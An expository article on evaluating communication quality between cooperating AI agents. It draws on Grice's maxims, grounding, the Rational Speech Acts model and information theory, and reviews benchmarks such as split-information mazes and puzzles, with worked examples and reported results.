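# Measuring Communication Quality in Multi-Agent Dialogue Beyond Task Success

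## What communication quality is and why task success does not measure it

An AI agent, as the term is used here, is a language model or other learned program that acts and exchanges messages to carry out a task. Agents working on the same task coordinate through these messages, which are usually in ordinary language. For example, one agent has read the error logs and another can restart the machines, or one knows the customer's budget and another makes the booking. Each has private information, meaning facts relevant to the task that its partner cannot see. The sender is the agent that produces a message, and the receiver is the agent that must act on it. Communication quality is a property of the messages. It depends on whether they give the receiver what it needs, at a reasonable length, and with no more certainty than the sender's evidence supports.

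Most evaluations measure the result rather than the messages. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey of work on agents built from large language models (LLMs), describes task completion as the predominant measure of performance, but one that gives little detail about why agents fail. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe (2019) observed that most papers on training agents to communicate added a message channel, saw the reward rise, and concluded that the agents were communicating. A rise in reward is useful but coarse evidence of communication. The same paper found that agents in simple games could send messages that predicted their own next action but had no effect on what the other agent did. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022) urged researchers to evaluate communicative efficiency as well as task success. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily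 Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) measures task performance, number of messages and message quality separately, although its quality measure labels the function of each utterance rather than rating how well the utterance performs it.

### Eight servers and three qualities

Suppose a data centre has eight servers, one for each combination of region (east or west), rack (A or B) and age (old or new). One server is faulty, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one. The sender knows which one it is, but the receiver does not. The receiver may restart exactly one server and succeeds if it is the faulty one.

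If the sender stays silent, the receiver has to guess and succeeds one time in eight. The message "east" leaves four candidates, so the receiver succeeds one time in four. "East, rack A" leaves two. "East, rack A, old" leaves one, and a receiver that understands the message succeeds every time.

Informativeness is how much a message reduces the receiver's uncertainty about what matters for the task. Information theory measures that reduction in bits, but for now we can count the servers the receiver has not ruled out. A paragraph on the data centre's cooling system may be true and detailed, but it is uninformative for this task because it rules out none of the eight servers.

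Concision is conveying what the receiver needs in few words, turns or tokens (a token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word). "East" is shorter than "east, rack A, old" but not more concise, because it leaves out two things the receiver needs.

The remaining quality, pragmatic calibration, has no settled definition. Pragmatics is the study of how people use and interpret language in context, beyond its literal meaning. In *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), calibration means that an answer sounds as certain to a listener as it is likely to be right, whether the certainty comes from a stated percentage or an authoritative tone. In *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026), it means that a model draws social conclusions as strongly as people do, for example about the competence of a speaker who says "about $500"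 to an insurance agent. From here on, the term is used more broadly than in *LACIE* and does not cover Mühlenbernd's sense. A sender is pragmatically calibrated when it fits what it says, how much it says and how certain it sounds to the receiver's knowledge and needs and to its own evidence. If the sender's only evidence were a sensor that is right seven times in ten, an unqualified "east, rack A, old" would be informative and concise but badly calibrated.

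### Grice's maxims

These ideas come from the study of human conversation, and chiefly from one lecture. The philosopher Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, started from the observation that talk is normally a cooperative effort with some common purpose. Participants therefore expect each other to contribute what that purpose requires at that stage, which Grice named the cooperative principle. Under it come four groups of maxims:

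- Quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than that.
- Quality: try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes avoiding ambiguity, being brief and being orderly.

Grice thought the same expectations hold outside conversation. If someone helping to mend a car hears that the job needs four screws, they should hand over four, not two or six.

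Grice had doubts about his maxims that matter for any attempt to score dialogue with them. One doubt was about the rule against saying too much, since excess information might only waste time. He answered that it can also confuse hearers by raising side issues, or mislead them because they assume the extra detail has a point. For example, a receiver that reads "east, rack A, old, fan replaced in March" may start to consider whether the fan matters.

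The maxims can also conflict when a speaker cannot be as informative as required without going beyond the evidence. Suppose the sender can establish the region from its logs but can only infer a probable rack. It can avoid both withholding useful information and overstating the evidence by saying how certain it is of each: "east for sure, probably rack A". *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) concludes from the maxims of quantity and quality that the confidence and elaborateness of a claim should be in proportion to what the speaker knows. A measure of message quality should therefore include stated certainty.

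Grice conceded that he had stated his maxims as if the purpose of conversation were the most effective exchange of information, which is too narrow because people also talk to influence one another. That purpose roughly fits two agents trying to fix the same server, but agents bargaining over a price are also trying to influence each other, so a low score on these qualities would mean much less for them.

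### Common ground

What counts as "required" depends on what the receiver already has. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use the term common ground for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that participants share and know that they share. In their account, a contribution has two parts. The speaker presents something, and the partner gives evidence of understanding it. This process, which they call grounding, continues until both believe that the partner has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

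In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, one person reads out "F six two" from a book's identification number, the other repeats it, and the first confirms. The repetition tells the first speaker nothing new about the number, but it serves as grounding, because it lets both people check that the number was heard correctly before they use it. Clark and Brennan therefore object to reading Grice's brevity as a demand on each utterance. Their principle of least collaborative effort holds that people try to minimise the work both parties do, from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. A sender that writes "the usual one" saves a few words, but the pair may then need three more turns to establish what it refers to.

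The principle that pairs minimise their joint effort is open to challenge as a description of how people behave. Davies (2006) derived predictions from this principle and from the rival principle that speakers spare their own effort, coded dialogues for the effort in each utterance, and found better support for the rival. Minimising joint effort is still a sensible standard for evaluators, who care about the total effort an exchange takes whether or not the agents try to minimise it.

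Speakers adapt to what a partner knows. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, cite a 1987 experiment by Isaacs and Clark in which people describing postcards of New York used only place names when they believed the addressee was a New Yorker and fuller descriptions otherwise. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) describes this adaptation in terms of prior belief, noting that a message that settles the matter for one listener can leave another uncertain, and that the adaptation is only as good as the speaker's estimate of what the listener knows.

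In the server example, suppose the receiver already knows from an alarm that the fault is in the east. If the sender is aware of this, "rack A, old" is the better message, but a sender with no way of knowing it should still send "east, rack A, old". An evaluator who can see both agents' information has to be careful not to blame that sender for including "east".

### The Rational Speech Acts model

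Grice's maxims give no numbers. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, supplied some with what became known as the Rational Speech Acts model. It treats speaking as a choice among possible utterances, each of which has a benefit and a cost. In its general form, the speaker's rule is

P(u | z) ∝ exp(a[log L(z | u) − C(u)])

Here z is the meaning the speaker wants to convey and u is a candidate utterance. L(z | u) is how strongly a literal listener would believe z after hearing u. A literal listener takes words at face value and, if nothing else favours one meaning, spreads belief equally over all the meanings the words fit. C(u) is the cost of the utterance, and a sets how strongly the speaker optimises. At a = 0 the speaker picks an utterance at random, and as a grows the speaker settles on the best one. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so each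 probability is the right-hand side for that utterance divided by the total over all candidate utterances, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

In this example, the faulty server is the old one in rack A in the east. The sender has four messages available, and each feature mentioned carries a penalty of 0.5. Logarithms are natural.

| Message | Servers left | L | C | Probability, a = 1 | Probability, a = 10 |
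|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| silence | 8 | 1/8 | 0 | 18% | under 1% |
| "east" | 4 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 22% | 2% |
| "east, rack A" | 2 | 1/2 | 1.0 | 27% | 12% |
| "east, rack A, old" | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 33% | 86% |

Each added feature doubles the literal listener's belief in the right server, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the benefit. This exceeds the feature's cost of 0.5, so the feature is worth mentioning. A fourth detail, such as the fan, could not raise L above 1 and would only add cost, so the rule penalises padding without a separate maxim.

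If the penalty per feature were more than 0.69, however, the best-scoring message would be silence, and the receiver would fail seven times in eight. The formula has no term for the harm done by restarting the wrong server. The evaluator decides how heavily to penalize each word by setting C, and setting it too high rewards agents for saying nothing.

The early evidence for the model is good but narrow. Frank and Goodman showed people sets of three simple shapes and asked them to bet on which word a speaker would use, or which shape a speaker meant. The model's predictions correlated with average bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. However, *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) treats every word as equally costly, so these correlations are not evidence for the model's cost term. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation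 as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) reviews later experiments that do support the term, in which listeners' interpretations shifted with the price of a message in dollars and with how hard it was to type.

The same review extends the rule in two ways that matter for calibration. A speaker who is unsure of the facts averages the benefit over what might be true, and a speaker with a topic in mind counts only information about that topic. The review also gives a reason to be careful when counting surplus words. Suppose there are three faces, one with a hat and glasses, one with glasses only and one with neither, and a speaker says "my friend has glasses". A listener who reasons about the speaker picks the face with glasses only, because "hat" would have identified the other face with glasses more clearly. Real speakers often say "glasses and no hat" anyway. Goodman and Frank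 suggest that the extra words may be a reasonable precaution when the speaker cannot be sure the listener will make that inference.

So far, the rule has helped language models more in choosing messages than in interpreting them. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) used a party game in which one player gives a clue to a hidden number on a scale such as hot to cold. Selecting clues by the model's reasoning produced significantly better ones than prompting alone. Applying the same reasoning to guessing did not significantly improve accuracy.

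### Good messages that fail and bad ones that succeed

In the eight-server example, the task can succeed or fail whether or not the message is good on the three qualities. If the sender writes "east, rack A, old" and the receiver restarts the right machine, the message is good and the task succeeds. If the receiver misreads that message and restarts the new server in the same rack, the task fails even though nothing is wrong with the message. If the sender writes only "east", the message is bad, and the receiver picks the wrong server three times in four. One time in four it picks correctly, and the task is recorded as a success.

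Task success does not distinguish a good message from a bad one followed by a lucky guess. If half the senders give all three features and half say only "east", and every receiver reads correctly, 62.5% of runs succeed, and one success in five follows a bad message. Task success also does not measure message length, so a sender that buries the three features in a page of log output scores as well as one that just states them.

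Task success is an even weaker measure of communication when retries are allowed. A receiver that may keep restarting servers until one works will always succeed with a silent sender, after 4.5 restarts on average. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. Two agents had to sort objects into bins, and each knew only some of the rules about where the objects went. With messages switched off, two small Llama models (open models from Meta) finished 81% and 85% of games. The best pair that could both ask for and offer information finished 59%, without the add-on that the researchers used to filter out invalid moves. The silent Llama pairs succeeded through repeated attempts and move patterns memorised in training. A Qwen model finished only 35% of games without messages, so the effect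 comes from particular models rather than from the game. The talking agents didn't communicate well either, since about 60% of the information they volunteered or supplied was redundant.

Thirty people then played with versions of the best model. They succeeded in 92% of games with a partner that communicated fully and 91% with a silent one, in about 19 moves either way. But the silent partner made nearly twice as many rejected placements, and people found it the most confusing of the four versions they tried.

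Besides succeeding through luck or persistence, agents can succeed while misunderstanding each other. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) trained pairs of agents to coordinate through signals they invented. The pairs earned the maximum reward with close to the fewest signals possible, yet the two agents interpreted the signals differently half the time on average. Agents that write English start from shared word meanings, so misunderstanding on that scale is probably less likely among them, but a high reward would not rule it out.

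Failure is just as hard to interpret, because a failure rate alone does not show whether poor communication contributed to it. In *CRAFT* (2026), a test of agents with partial views of a shared building task, the quality of individual messages did not distinguish successful turns from unsuccessful ones. In *CooperBench* (2026), where coding agents work on the same software, messages reduced clashes between the agents' edits but did not raise the success rate. These messages were a large part of the problem because they were full of repetition, unanswered questions and false information.

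*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of failure. The message format may prevent the sender from conveying what the receiver needs, as when it allows only one of the three features. The format may allow the right facts, but the sender may fail to choose them. Or the receiver may get everything it needs and misuse it. Each failure needs a different fix, and only the second is clearly the sender's fault.

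### Agreement is a separate matter

Consensus, or agreement among agents on one answer, is no better a measure of communication quality than task success, though evaluators sometimes use it as one. Suppose the two agents must name the same server before anyone restarts it. If the sender has the right answer but defers to a confident receiver, they agree on a healthy server instead of the faulty one. Conversely, they may fail to agree because the receiver rejects an accurate, well-judged message. Two copies of one model may also pick the same server without exchanging any messages, because they tend to guess alike.

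## Setting up a test in which messages matter

A test can measure communication only if the agents need to communicate. They didn't need to in Peng and colleagues' sorting game, where some pairs did well in silence. When setting up a test, an evaluator splits the necessary facts between the agents, picks a task whose answer a program can check, makes sure neither agent can succeed alone, and decides which models to pair.

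### Designing the task

An evaluator can give all the private information to one agent or divide it between the two. In a map task from *CollabSim* (2026), a guide sees a route on a map, and a follower who sees only the landmarks has to redraw the route from the guide's directions. The eight-server example is one-sided in the same way. In *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025), one agent knows only the order of a row of shapes, and the other knows only each shape's colour. A two-sided split like this tests asking as well as telling, because each agent has to find out what the other knows. *MASBench* (2026) uses a two-sided split outside puzzles, giving each of two agents only some of the linked pieces of evidence needed to answer a question.

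The format of the answer affects how reliably a program can check it. In *AsymPuzl*, each agent edits a structured list of positions, shapes and colours, so a program can simply compare the list with the solution. If agents only talk, the evaluator usually needs another language model to extract their answer from the conversation, which adds a source of error. Partial credit also helps, because pass-or-fail scoring gives a pair that nearly succeeded the same score as a pair that made no progress.

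The evaluator can check that neither agent can succeed alone by giving each one its half of the facts and asking for the answer. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formally requires that the two halves together determine the answer and that neither half does so by itself. It also requires that the same facts have several equally good descriptions. For example, a grid can have its first row at the top or the bottom. The agents then have to agree on a description before they can use the facts. *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), based on a cooperative cooking game, also makes the agents depend on each other's actions. Each agent has its own environment and its own permitted actions, so it has to ask its partner for whatever it cannot get or do itself.

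The remaining choice is which models to pair. Two copies of one model have the same skill, which makes it easier to attribute a poor result to the conversation. But copies also share habits, and may understand each other's vague messages better than a different model would. Pairs of different models better resemble a deployment where agents from different companies interact, but their results are harder to interpret because they reflect two levels of skill. The results may also depend on which model speaks first, so the evaluator should run each pair in both orders.

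### What each baseline isolates

A team's score means little without something to compare it with. Suppose the first agent in the server example now knows only the faulty machine's region and rack, while the second knows only the machine's age and performs the one restart allowed per run.

| Baseline | Success rate | What the comparison with a talking pair isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess among eight servers | 12.5% | Whether the agents used any facts at all |
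| Second agent, no messages | 25% | What the messages added |
| Two independent silent attempts, either may succeed | 43.75% | Whether talking was a better use of compute than a second try |
| One agent with all the facts | 100% | What was lost by splitting the facts |

If a talking pair succeeds 40% of the time, its messages helped, because a silent attempt succeeds only 25% of the time. But two silent attempts, one per agent, would do slightly better than the pair, provided something can tell which attempt worked. The full-information baseline, the success rate of one agent that has everything the team knows, is 100%, so the pair's 60-point shortfall suggests that the agents lost a lot in communication. If that baseline were only 45%, the same 40% would suggest that they lost very little and that the task itself was hard.

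Counting tokens is a fairer way to compare compute than matching the number of agents, because agents that talk use extra tokens to write and read messages.

### The Collaboration Gap

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney et al., 2025) tested 32 models on a task of this kind. Each maze was a 6×6 grid, with walls in about 30% of the cells and a solution of seven to nine steps on average. Two agents each received a copy of the maze with roughly half the cells hidden, and the two copies together showed every cell. The agents had up to 50 turns to reach the goal. They had to agree on every move and make one move at a time, but could otherwise talk however they liked. A language model then extracted the agreed route, and a program checked it under many possible coordinate systems, so that pairs would not fail merely for counting from zero or from the bottom-left corner.

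Each model also worked alone, with either the full map or both half-hidden copies, which together contained all the information but had to be combined. The difference in performance between these conditions measures how hard it is to combine partial maps. Any further drop when the model works with another instance of itself comes from doing the task jointly.

The main outcome measure was (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75. Alone with the full map, about half the models were nearly perfect. About a third did significantly worse with the two half-hidden copies. Nearly all did worse when paired with their own copy, though by very different amounts:

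| Model paired with its own copy | Average score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok-3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

GPT-5 lost almost nothing. Small models trained to imitate larger ones tended to lose the most, but size alone does not explain the results, since Grok-3-mini did far better than Grok-3. The table also shows why partial credit should not replace the success rate. GPT-4.1-mini's pairs solved one maze in a hundred but still scored 0.39, which could be mistaken for moderate progress.

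Some pairs failed because they never agreed on a coordinate system. In one conversation between two copies of Grok-3, the first agent gave positions as (row, column) without saying so, and the second used (column, row), so they took (1,2) to be different cells. The start and goal were both on the diagonal, where both orders give the same coordinates, so the opening messages did not reveal the mismatch. By contrast, o3 opened by stating its coordinate system and the starting position, describing its map and asking for the missing cells. GPT-4.1-mini explained only what the map symbols meant.

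To test whether this kind of grounding is associated with better results, Davidson and colleagues had language models annotate 50 conversations from each of 53 pairings. Each agent earned one point each for aligning on the start and goal, sharing its map and trying to merge the two maps. The pair earned two more points if it merged the maps at the outset, or one if it did so gradually. The total, divided by eight, had a correlation of 0.69 with the average outcome across the pairings. After controls for model strength, model family, maze complexity and token use, full grounding was still associated with an outcome about 0.30 higher than no grounding. Planning more than three moves ahead mediated roughly 38% of that association, but it had no reliable benefit for pairs that had done no grounding.

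The correlation does not prove that grounding causes success, and the researchers warn that a moderately strong unmeasured factor could weaken the link through planning. A separate experiment gives better evidence that the opening matters. They let o3 start a conversation with a weak model, then replaced o3 with a second copy of the weak model. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of both weak models they tried. Since o3 had seen only half the map, it could not have passed on a complete solution. Bringing o3 in after two weak models had been talking for a while helped less.

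Speaking order also affected how well mixed pairs did. o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.86 when Gemini 2.5 Flash opened the conversation but only 0.48 when paired with a copy of itself, so testing it only with itself would have underestimated it.

Part of the measured gap may come from the procedure. A model working alone wrote a whole route and could revise it once, while a pair had to agree on each step. The instructions also told agents that the game was timed and that they should hurry, which may have discouraged them from spending messages on coordinates. The grading was also imperfect. The failed GPT-5 runs came from an unforeseen notation for rows and columns, and some Claude Sonnet 4 pairs failed because they split up to explore, which the rules did not forbid.

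### Later work on the same task

Sun and colleagues extended the design to 32 puzzles and 11 models, which helps show whether the gap is peculiar to mazes. They define the collaboration tax as a model's average score with all the facts minus the average score of two copies with half the facts each. In every model, the tax relative to the solo score was largest for spatial puzzles and smallest for constraint puzzles, such as assigning items under a set of rules. The weakest models lost about half their solo score. Unlike the maze study's two solo conditions, this definition does not separate the difficulty of combining two partial views from the difficulty of conversing.

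Sun and colleagues found four common faults in failed conversations: agents made up facts, did not ask for information they lacked, did not combine the two views, or accepted an answer without rechecking it. Adding an instruction against each fault to the prompt recovered about 38% (±14 points) of the tax. A good part of the gap measured with one prompt may therefore disappear with another, so evaluators should report the prompt along with the score.

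*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) kept the 6×6 mazes but restricted the messages. Over four rounds, agents took turns sending either a proposed next move or a probability for each possible move. For the language models tested, stated probabilities were mostly no better than bare moves. When a small trained network corrected the probabilities before they were passed on, success rates were at least double those with uncorrected probabilities, but still far below those of a specially trained maze solver.

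### When cooperation is optional

Forcing agents to depend on each other makes success informative about their communication, but it leaves out a common situation in which one agent could do the job alone and a partner might only speed it up. *Beyond Task Success*, a 2026 extension of Collab-Overcooked, adds kitchen layouts in which either agent can finish the task alone. Success in these layouts is not evidence of communication, so the evaluation checks the record of each run for duplicated work, useful signals, and timely answers to requests.

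Across three families of language models, high success often came with redundant actions, late or unfulfilled requests and corrections by the program that checks moves. Results also depended strongly on which model had which role. Prompting agents to reason about their partner's beliefs and intentions improved some of these measures but did not reliably remove the failures. *Who Is Helping Whom?* found a similar pattern when people played Overcooked with AI agents that earlier work had called cooperative because of their high scores. Teammates relied very little on each other's actions.

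Optional cooperation is a good test of whether agents send messages at the right times, which a forced split cannot measure. The test needs a solo run as a baseline. If one agent finishes as quickly as two, the best policy may be to send nothing, and an evaluator who rewards messages in that layout will reward wasted effort.

### Teams against independent attempts

Messages can matter even if every agent starts with the same facts. Agents that search separately discover different things, and each discovery is private until its finder shares it. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave teams of identical agents a shared message log and shared files, then compared each team's result with the best result from the same number of agents working independently.

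Their main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 games, with 64 single-agent runs per game, and calculated how often at least one of k independent agents would succeed. If s of n single runs succeeded, that probability is

best@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. In one game, six of the 64 runs succeeded, which gives 25.9% for three independent agents. Teams of three solved it in 90% of trials. Averaged over all the games, teams of five solved 8.0% and five independent agents 2.2%, and it would have taken 33 independent agents to match the team. The gain came from only a few games, because most were beyond this model with or without teammates.

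The teams used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents. The extra tokens do not account for the result, since the 33 independent agents would have used 4.9 times as many as the team of five. But the teams' advantage depended on a large budget. Independent agents were ahead until each agent had used about 400,000 output tokens. In two games where the researchers divided one agent's allowance of moves among five teammates, the team did worse than the single agent.

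Park and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model of a task that has several stages. Let Xᵢⱼ be the time agent i needs for stage j. Then

T(independent) = minᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ and T(team) = Σⱼ minᵢ Xᵢⱼ

Suppose one agent needs one hour for the first stage and five for the second, while another needs four and two. Working independently, each takes six hours. If they share progress after each stage, they finish in three, because the faster agent at each stage does the work for both. With only one stage, sharing would save no time. The model also assumes that agents can tell when a stage is complete. If they cannot, an agent may abandon its own good work for another agent's bad work.

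That may be why communication showed no benefit on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks whose official check runs only after the agents finish. A single attempt succeeded 52.5% of the time, a team of two 60.7%, and at least one of two independent attempts 62.4%. The last two differ by only about one and a half tasks, over a handful of trials, which is too little to show that communication hurt. The scoring also favoured the independent attempts, because they had two chances to pass while the team submitted one joint result.

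The teams shared files as well as messages, so their advantage in this comparison reflects the whole shared workspace, not messages alone. The logs do contain cases where a message itself was useful. In a task about packing shapes into a small rectangle, one agent rebuilt a teammate's slow method from its description in the log, without reading the code, and turned it into the basis of a record score.

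### How a test goes wrong

Even when the facts are split correctly, agents may be able to guess them. Shi and colleagues' mazes started in the top-left corner and ended in the bottom-right, so the correct next move was down or right 97% of the time. An agent that always answered "down" would get about half of the individual moves right, rather than the quarter expected if all four moves were equally likely. This affects how their results should be interpreted, because the trained correction for GPT-5.4-nano did about as well as a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with even odds on down and right. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the rule. A guessing baseline should therefore use the actual frequencies of the answers, and varying the start and goal would remove most of this bias.

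Feedback can also replace messages. In some versions of *AsymPuzl*, the program told each agent which of its positions were wrong. The agent that knew the pieces but not their order could, in principle, keep rearranging the wrong ones until all were correct, without reading its partner's messages. GPT-4o's success rose from 43% to 63% with this feedback, although with 30 puzzles per condition the difference is uncertain. A run with the same feedback but no messages would measure how much of any improvement does not depend on communication.

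A different problem is that a test can't show whether agents can pick out what matters if they can paste their whole private view into one message. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 solved every *AsymPuzl* puzzle, up to 20 pieces long. They usually did so in two turns by sending each other everything they knew, which is a sensible strategy for the agents. Longer views with irrelevant facts would force them to select, as would a fixed token budget like the one in the MT-PingEval benchmark.

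A puzzle this simple can still identify agents that fail to communicate at all. GPT-3.5-turbo solved every five-piece puzzle when it had all the facts and none when it worked in a pair, where it tended to ignore its partner's messages. Sending more information is not always enough either. When Shi and colleagues passed each agent's full response to the next, the agents solved almost none of the mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of them when it saw the full map.

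Instructions can cause failures that look like poor communication. In early trials, Cadet and colleagues noticed that some agents were not sharing information. They suspected that the agents assumed their partner could see their actions, so they changed the prompt to say that the partner would see only the message.

Finally, a task may be too hard even with full information. In the maze study, most models working alone with both half-hidden copies did much worse once the grid was larger than 6×6. If a pair of these models fails on a 10×10 maze, the evaluator cannot tell whether the conversation or the difficulty of the maze caused the failure. For GPT-5, the mazes were too easy. Its pairs solved nearly every 6×6 maze and did only slightly worse on 8×8 and 10×10 ones. No single difficulty suits every model, so an evaluator has to find a level for each model at which one agent with all the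 facts nearly always succeeds but a pair can still fail.

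## Measuring what a message tells its receiver and whether the receiver uses it

In a test that makes messages necessary, an evaluator can measure how much a message could have told the receiver and whether the receiver acted differently because of it. One doesn't imply the other, since a receiver may ignore a message that contains everything it needs or act differently because of one that contains nothing useful. The evaluator can measure the content with information theory, but has to change the message and see whether the receiver's behavior changes to find out whether the receiver used it.

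### Counting information in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. If X is what the receiver needs to know, and p(x) is the probability of each possibility, then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats. Eight equally likely servers have an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The message "East" leaves four servers, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit of information. "East, rack A, old" leaves no uncertainty, so it carries all 3 bits.

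Mutual information is the average gain over all the messages M that the sender might send:

I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X | M)

H(X | M) is the average entropy that remains after the receiver reads the message. If the receiver already knows something, K, the right quantity is the conditional mutual information:

I(X; M | K) = H(X | K) − H(X | K, M)

A receiver that already knows the fault is in the east starts with only 2 bits of uncertainty. For this receiver, "east, rack A, old" carries 2 bits and "east" carries none. An evaluator therefore can't score a message without knowing what the receiver knew.

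Unreliable evidence carries much less information than one might expect. If a machine is equally likely to be faulty or not, a sensor that is right 70% of the time provides only 0.12 bits of information about its state.

Entropy can mislead when an evaluator scores a single message. Suppose one server causes half of all faults and seven others share the rest equally, which gives an entropy of 2.4 bits. The message "It isn't the usual one" leaves seven equally likely servers and 2.8 bits, so a true and useful message has made the receiver more uncertain. A better measure is the change in the probability the receiver gives to the server that is actually faulty, which here doubles from 1/14 to 1/7, a gain of 1 bit. Averaged over all messages, both methods give the same mutual information, but only the second gives a negative score to a message that makes the receiver think the truth is less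 likely.

This second method amounts to comparing log loss before and after the message. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the true outcome. The lowest average log loss achievable with given evidence equals the outcome's remaining entropy once that evidence is known.

Equal amounts of information can differ in value, depending on the task. Bits measure only how much a message tells the receiver about the question the evaluator chose. Each feature of the faulty server carries 1 bit, but if the receiver may restart only one machine, learning the region raises its chance of success by 12.5 percentage points, then learning the rack adds another 25, and then learning the age adds another 50.

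### Two honest reports that settle nothing

Agents often exchange conclusions rather than evidence. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen show how much information this can lose. In their example, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. The order and the delivery are independent, and each is equally likely to be either type. The question is whether the customer got the right one.

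The chance of a match is 50% whichever connector type the first agent sees, so it reports 50%. The other agent reports 50% for the same reason. Both reports are honest and correct, but neither agent learns anything from them. If the agents had exchanged connector types instead, they would have known whether the connectors matched.

The loss can be calculated in general. Let Y be the outcome, S the information all agents share, U their private evidence, and P* the probabilities that perfectly accurate agents would report. The best possible forecast has an expected log loss of H(Y | S, P*) if it uses the reports and H(Y | S, U) if it uses the evidence. The cost of sending probabilities in place of evidence is the difference:

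Δ = H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U)

Each report follows from S and U, so anyone who has S and U learns nothing more from P*. That means H(Y | S, U) = H(Y | S, U, P*), and therefore

Δ = H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U, P*) = I(Y; U | S, P*)

The information lost is what someone who had read all the reports could still learn from the evidence. In the connector example, the reports leave 1 bit of uncertainty and the evidence leaves none, so the loss is 1 bit, which is everything there was to learn.

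The same example shows why informativeness has to be conditional on the receiver's knowledge. On its own, "the customer ordered type A" carries zero bits about whether the delivery matches, but it carries 1 bit for a receiver that knows which type was in the box. An evaluator who calculated I(Y; M) instead of I(Y; M | K) would score the only message that answers the question as zero.

Probabilities are enough when the agents' private evidence is independent once the outcome and the shared information are fixed. The correct combination of n reports is then

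logit P(Y | S, U) = Σ logit Pᵢ* − (n − 1) logit P(Y | S)

where logit p is log[p / (1 − p)], the logarithm of the odds. The subtraction is there because every agent has already counted the shared information. Suppose a machine is as likely to be faulty as not, and a shared inspection that is right three times in four finds a fault. The odds are now 3 to 1. Three agents each have a private sensor that is right seven times in ten, and all three sensors indicate a fault. Each agent multiplies the odds by 7/3 and reports 7 to 1. Multiplying the three reports gives 343 to 1, which counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice gives the correct odds of about 38 to 1. In Chu and Shen's experiment with an inspection this reliable, the correction reduced the log loss from 0.638 to 0.398 nats.

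### Sufficiency, selection and use

Chu and Shen distinguish three kinds of failure, one for each of three requirements: the message format must be sufficient, the sender must select the right evidence, and the receiver must use it. They tested each requirement on artificial tasks where they could calculate the exact answer. They mainly used Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, with a small Gemma model as a check.

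To test sufficiency, they extended the connector example so that the product also had to meet the order's capacity and temperature requirements. A program that pooled the agents' probabilities, using the correction above, got 44 of 60 cases right, while the final model got all 60 right when it received the specifications themselves. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so the format of the reports caused the lower score. The pooled reports' accuracy of 73% was also barely better than always answering "incompatible", which would be right for 72% of the possible combinations of order and product, since the task's rules make only 18 of the 64 compatible.

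The researchers then varied how much information the reports should lose. Across nine settings, the 27B model's extra log loss stayed within 0.020 nats of the calculated value. The formula predicted the 9B model's extra loss poorly, because that model made mistakes of its own. In six of the nine settings, pooled reports appeared to do better than the full evidence, because the 9B model sometimes gave invalid answers when reading the evidence, and each one added a heavy penalty.

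In the selection task, one agent had a manual with a yes-or-no decision for each of 16 or 64 error codes, and the other knew which code the machine was showing. If the agent with the manual speaks without knowing the code, it has to cover every code its partner might need, so the number of bits grows in proportion to the size of the manual. If the partner names the code first, it needs 6 bits to identify one code among 64, and the reply takes 1 bit.

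With a 64-token message budget, asking first produced 100 correct answers out of 100 for both Qwen models. Sending as many entries as would fit, without knowing the code, produced 74 correct answers. When both agents knew the code from the start, both methods scored 100, so the advantage came from knowing what to send. Asking first reduced the 27B model's log loss by 0.484 nats more when the code was private than when it was public.

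The score of 74 overstates the quality of the messages sent without the code, which included the right entry in only 29 of the 100 cases. The other correct answers came from guessing between two options. When the 9B model chose which entries to send, the right one reached the reader in 10 cases, yet the team answered 66 correctly. Checking which facts arrived revealed these omissions, which the accuracy score largely hid.

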